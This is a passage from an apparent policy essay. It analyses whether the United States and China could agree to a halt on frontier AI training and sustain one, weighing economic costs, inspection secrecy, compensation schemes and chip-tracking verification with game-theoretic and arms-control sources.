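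The United States might also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their own draft agreement, along with the costs to industry and financial markets. Gan assumes instead that the gap would stay the same during a pause. The United States would probably lose part of its lead, since American companies could keep selling their better models, but Chinese developers could narrow the gap by training existing models on the output of American ones. An American president would have to defend both that loss and the fall in share prices to voters.

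Market losses are a bigger obstacle to signing a halt than to keeping one because they would come early. Investors would sell as soon as a halt looked likely, perhaps during negotiations, and a government could back out before signing. A year later, much of the damage would be over. Furman also roughly estimates that the end of the AI boom would do far less damage than a recession, although the estimate leaves out the possibility of a financial panic.

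On economic cost alone, the United States would probably reach its limit before China, unless American share prices had already fallen for other reasons.

### Chinese secrecy

China's state plans are weak evidence that its window would close first, since a basic halt would leave most of the AI+ initiative in place. Military-civil fusion, the other reason people usually give, is a better argument, but most of what the PLA asks for doesn't need frontier models.

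Inspection is a stronger reason to expect trouble in China. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less and be just as safe. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating may also reveal where the country is weak, and the other side could use that knowledge to attack it or to build better weapons against it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

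In Coe and Vaynman's model, this problem can prevent an agreement. If inspection revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could inspect more closely.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections could never reassure the rest of the world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

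Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in a state that controls the press, hides much of its economy and politics, and has the relevant sites run by forces that also protect the regime. This describes China far better than the United States. American companies also have trade secrets, and the Pentagon would not welcome Chinese inspectors. But foreign visitors might learn a great deal about how the government stays in power from a Chinese police data centre, while they would learn little about this from an American commercial one.

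Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves this danger out. One way to include it is to raise the cost of monitoring for China alone. Gan's model sets that cost at 27 units, and no agreement can start if it is above 47. Because both countries have to accept, the window closes if either one passes that limit. If secrecy raised China's monitoring cost by 75%, China would close the window even if its economic dependence on AI stayed the same.

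Wider use of AI makes this worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily one can tell their military uses from civilian ones and by how many uses they have. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but the technology has few uses, so West Germany could let inspectors into its reactors without exposing its armed forces. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology have many uses, and their military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. Countries have reached almost no agreements to limit such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same two problems and conclude that controls on military AI will fail.

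That conclusion applies less to a halt on frontier training. A limit on the size of training runs covers civilian and military models alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, in buildings that might contain other secrets. As more Chinese police stations, ministries and military units install AI chips, inspectors would have more sensitive places to visit. Dependence on deployed AI can therefore make a halt harder to accept even if it leaves every deployed system running.

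China may also prefer to wait. Vaynman and Volpe note that it seems unwilling to discuss limits on nuclear arms until it catches up with the United States. If Chinese leaders believe the reports of a 3 per cent gap in AI, they may see a halt as a way to keep China in second place just before it catches up. If they instead share Ahmed's view that China is falling behind, a halt looks more attractive because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

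China's window is more likely to close first if a halt requires inspectors to enter government and military sites. If inspectors only have to visit commercial training centres, American economic losses would probably be the bigger obstacle.

### Fear of the rival and fear of losing control

Leaders' fear of a race may matter more than their countries' dependence on AI, and Gan's formulas give some support for this. When the follower's pause cost doubles, the agreement ends at month 3.7. If leaders in both countries also came to believe that a race had a 47 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of 40 per cent, the agreement would last until around month 13. That modest change of opinion would recover more than half of the time lost when the pause cost doubled.

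Fear of the rival works in the other direction. If both governments valued control of advanced AI at 5 units instead of 4, with everything else at Gan's baseline, the agreement would last until about month 14.2, ending slightly earlier than if the leader's pause cost had doubled. Leaders who thought AI would decide who dominates the next century might value control at much more than 5 units.

A close race can end the chance of an agreement even if neither country's costs or beliefs change. Gan gives the follower more computing power, so that it borrows 41 per cent of its early progress instead of 81 per cent. The agreement then ends at month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can overtake it in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start. Halving the flow of ideas to the follower would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. American limits on chips and distillation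 might therefore give both countries more time to respond to cheating, though chip controls also raise China's cost of a halt.

In Gan's model, an agreement works best when leaders fear catastrophe enough to want one but would still respond if the other side broke it. Much of the model comes from a scenario in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, though Gan's baseline uses milder risks. At 80 per cent, a leading side that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. An agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly. At 28 per cent, cooperation would be worth less and the agreement would end almost as soon as it began.

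Both fears are visible in 2026. Chow (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026) reported that Chinese advances had put more pressure on American companies and left Washington facing a major policy choice. In September, ABC News (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about AI's dangers, while China continued to close the gap with the United States. So far the rivalry has affected policy more than concern about the dangers has, since Washington has tightened chip controls and neither government has limited AI training.

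Beliefs can also change much faster than economies. An accident that frightened both countries' leaders could reopen a window that dependence seemed to have closed, and a sudden breakthrough by one side could close it within weeks. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between countries that had avoided it. Fear may therefore matter more than dependence, but it is little help in predicting which side would refuse first. The economic and inspection costs can be at least partly measured, and they determine how frightened each government would have to be before it accepted a halt.

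### Exempting deployed models

If pause costs are too high or too unequal, the simplest remedy is to leave existing models alone, as the basic halt does. In the worked example, suppose half the increase in the follower's pause cost came from a threat to its deployed AI. Removing that threat would lower the cost from 0.4 to 0.3 and extend the agreement from month 3.7 to about month 11.6.

The exemption would do little for investors who have paid for future models, so it would remove less of the likely cost to the United States than of the cost to China. It would also become more dangerous as existing models get better at AI research.

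### Sharing the benefits

The country that loses less could compensate the other, but only while both comply. In the example, if the leader pays the follower 0.1 units, half of the follower's extra loss, each country gains 1.4 from cooperating and the agreement again lasts until about month 11.6. If the leader pays the full 0.2, the agreement lasts until month 14.6, as it would if the leader's own loss from pausing had doubled. But if the time to catch a cheating leader also shrinks, full compensation would make cheating so tempting for the leader that the agreement would end at month 2.2, while with an equal split it would last until about month 7.3. Splitting the extra loss is therefore safer when nobody knows how fast the leader could cheat.

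In most proposals, the United States would compensate China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that China could receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic benefits. If the American pause cost is higher, however, the model implies that China would compensate the United States. American voters might find it strange to accept money from Beijing for stopping their own companies, so China could offer something less visible, such as better access to its markets or a secure supply of rare minerals.

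Promises of future payment may also be hard to believe. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why countries sometimes fight even when both know that a peaceful deal would leave them better off. A country that is about to become stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the countries would save by avoiding a conflict. For example, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, two very patient countries would fail to agree once one side's chance of winning was about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

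If the United States promised to share its AI gains with China after a halt ended, American laboratories could then move ahead so quickly that China would have no way to enforce the promise. Payments during the halt are more believable, because both countries have paused development and either can stop cooperating if the money stops. But hidden computing power would keep growing, so the country owed money might still worry about how long the balance of power would last.

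What the countries share also matters. Powell discusses cases in which a concession itself makes the other side stronger, such as handing over a mountain pass. A series of small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that suddenly changes the military balance can. Annual payments or medical discoveries would be fairly safe to share. A large shipment of AI chips or a model that is good at cyber attacks would be riskier, because it could give the recipient the means to cheat.

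Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising country would not simply agree to limit its future power. Countries have done so by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. A halt would be a bargain of this kind, since it would prevent the shift in power instead of compensating for it afterwards. It could work only if each country could monitor the other for secret growth in power.

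### Monitoring mainly the leader

Countries do not have to accept equal amounts of monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two countries agree to monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, because China has too few chips to do much on its own. The benefit sharing they suggest is part of this scenario.

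This would remove much of China's fear of inspection. The division of chips is also plausible, since the United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in early 2026. But this approach would place more of the burden on the country that probably has the higher economic cost, and it would fail in Gan's baseline, where the follower is a serious threat. By month 18, deterring the follower takes 0.054 findings a month, compared with 0.032 for the leader, so the follower needs closer monitoring. Monitoring mainly the leader makes sense only while China could not catch up in secret, and every large Chinese chip factory makes that less certain.

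It may be better to make monitoring less intrusive for both sides. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them, instead of searching for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such clusters in different places might be able to train a large model together. Inspectors would have trouble finding them all once they were built. If they tracked the chips, inspectors also wouldn't need to enter the many data centres that have no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks.

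Where sensitive sites do have AI chips, the countries could restrict the connections between the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the equipment, but not read any code. China might accept this in a police data centre more readily than a search of the centre's files, though it would still have to let the inspectors in.
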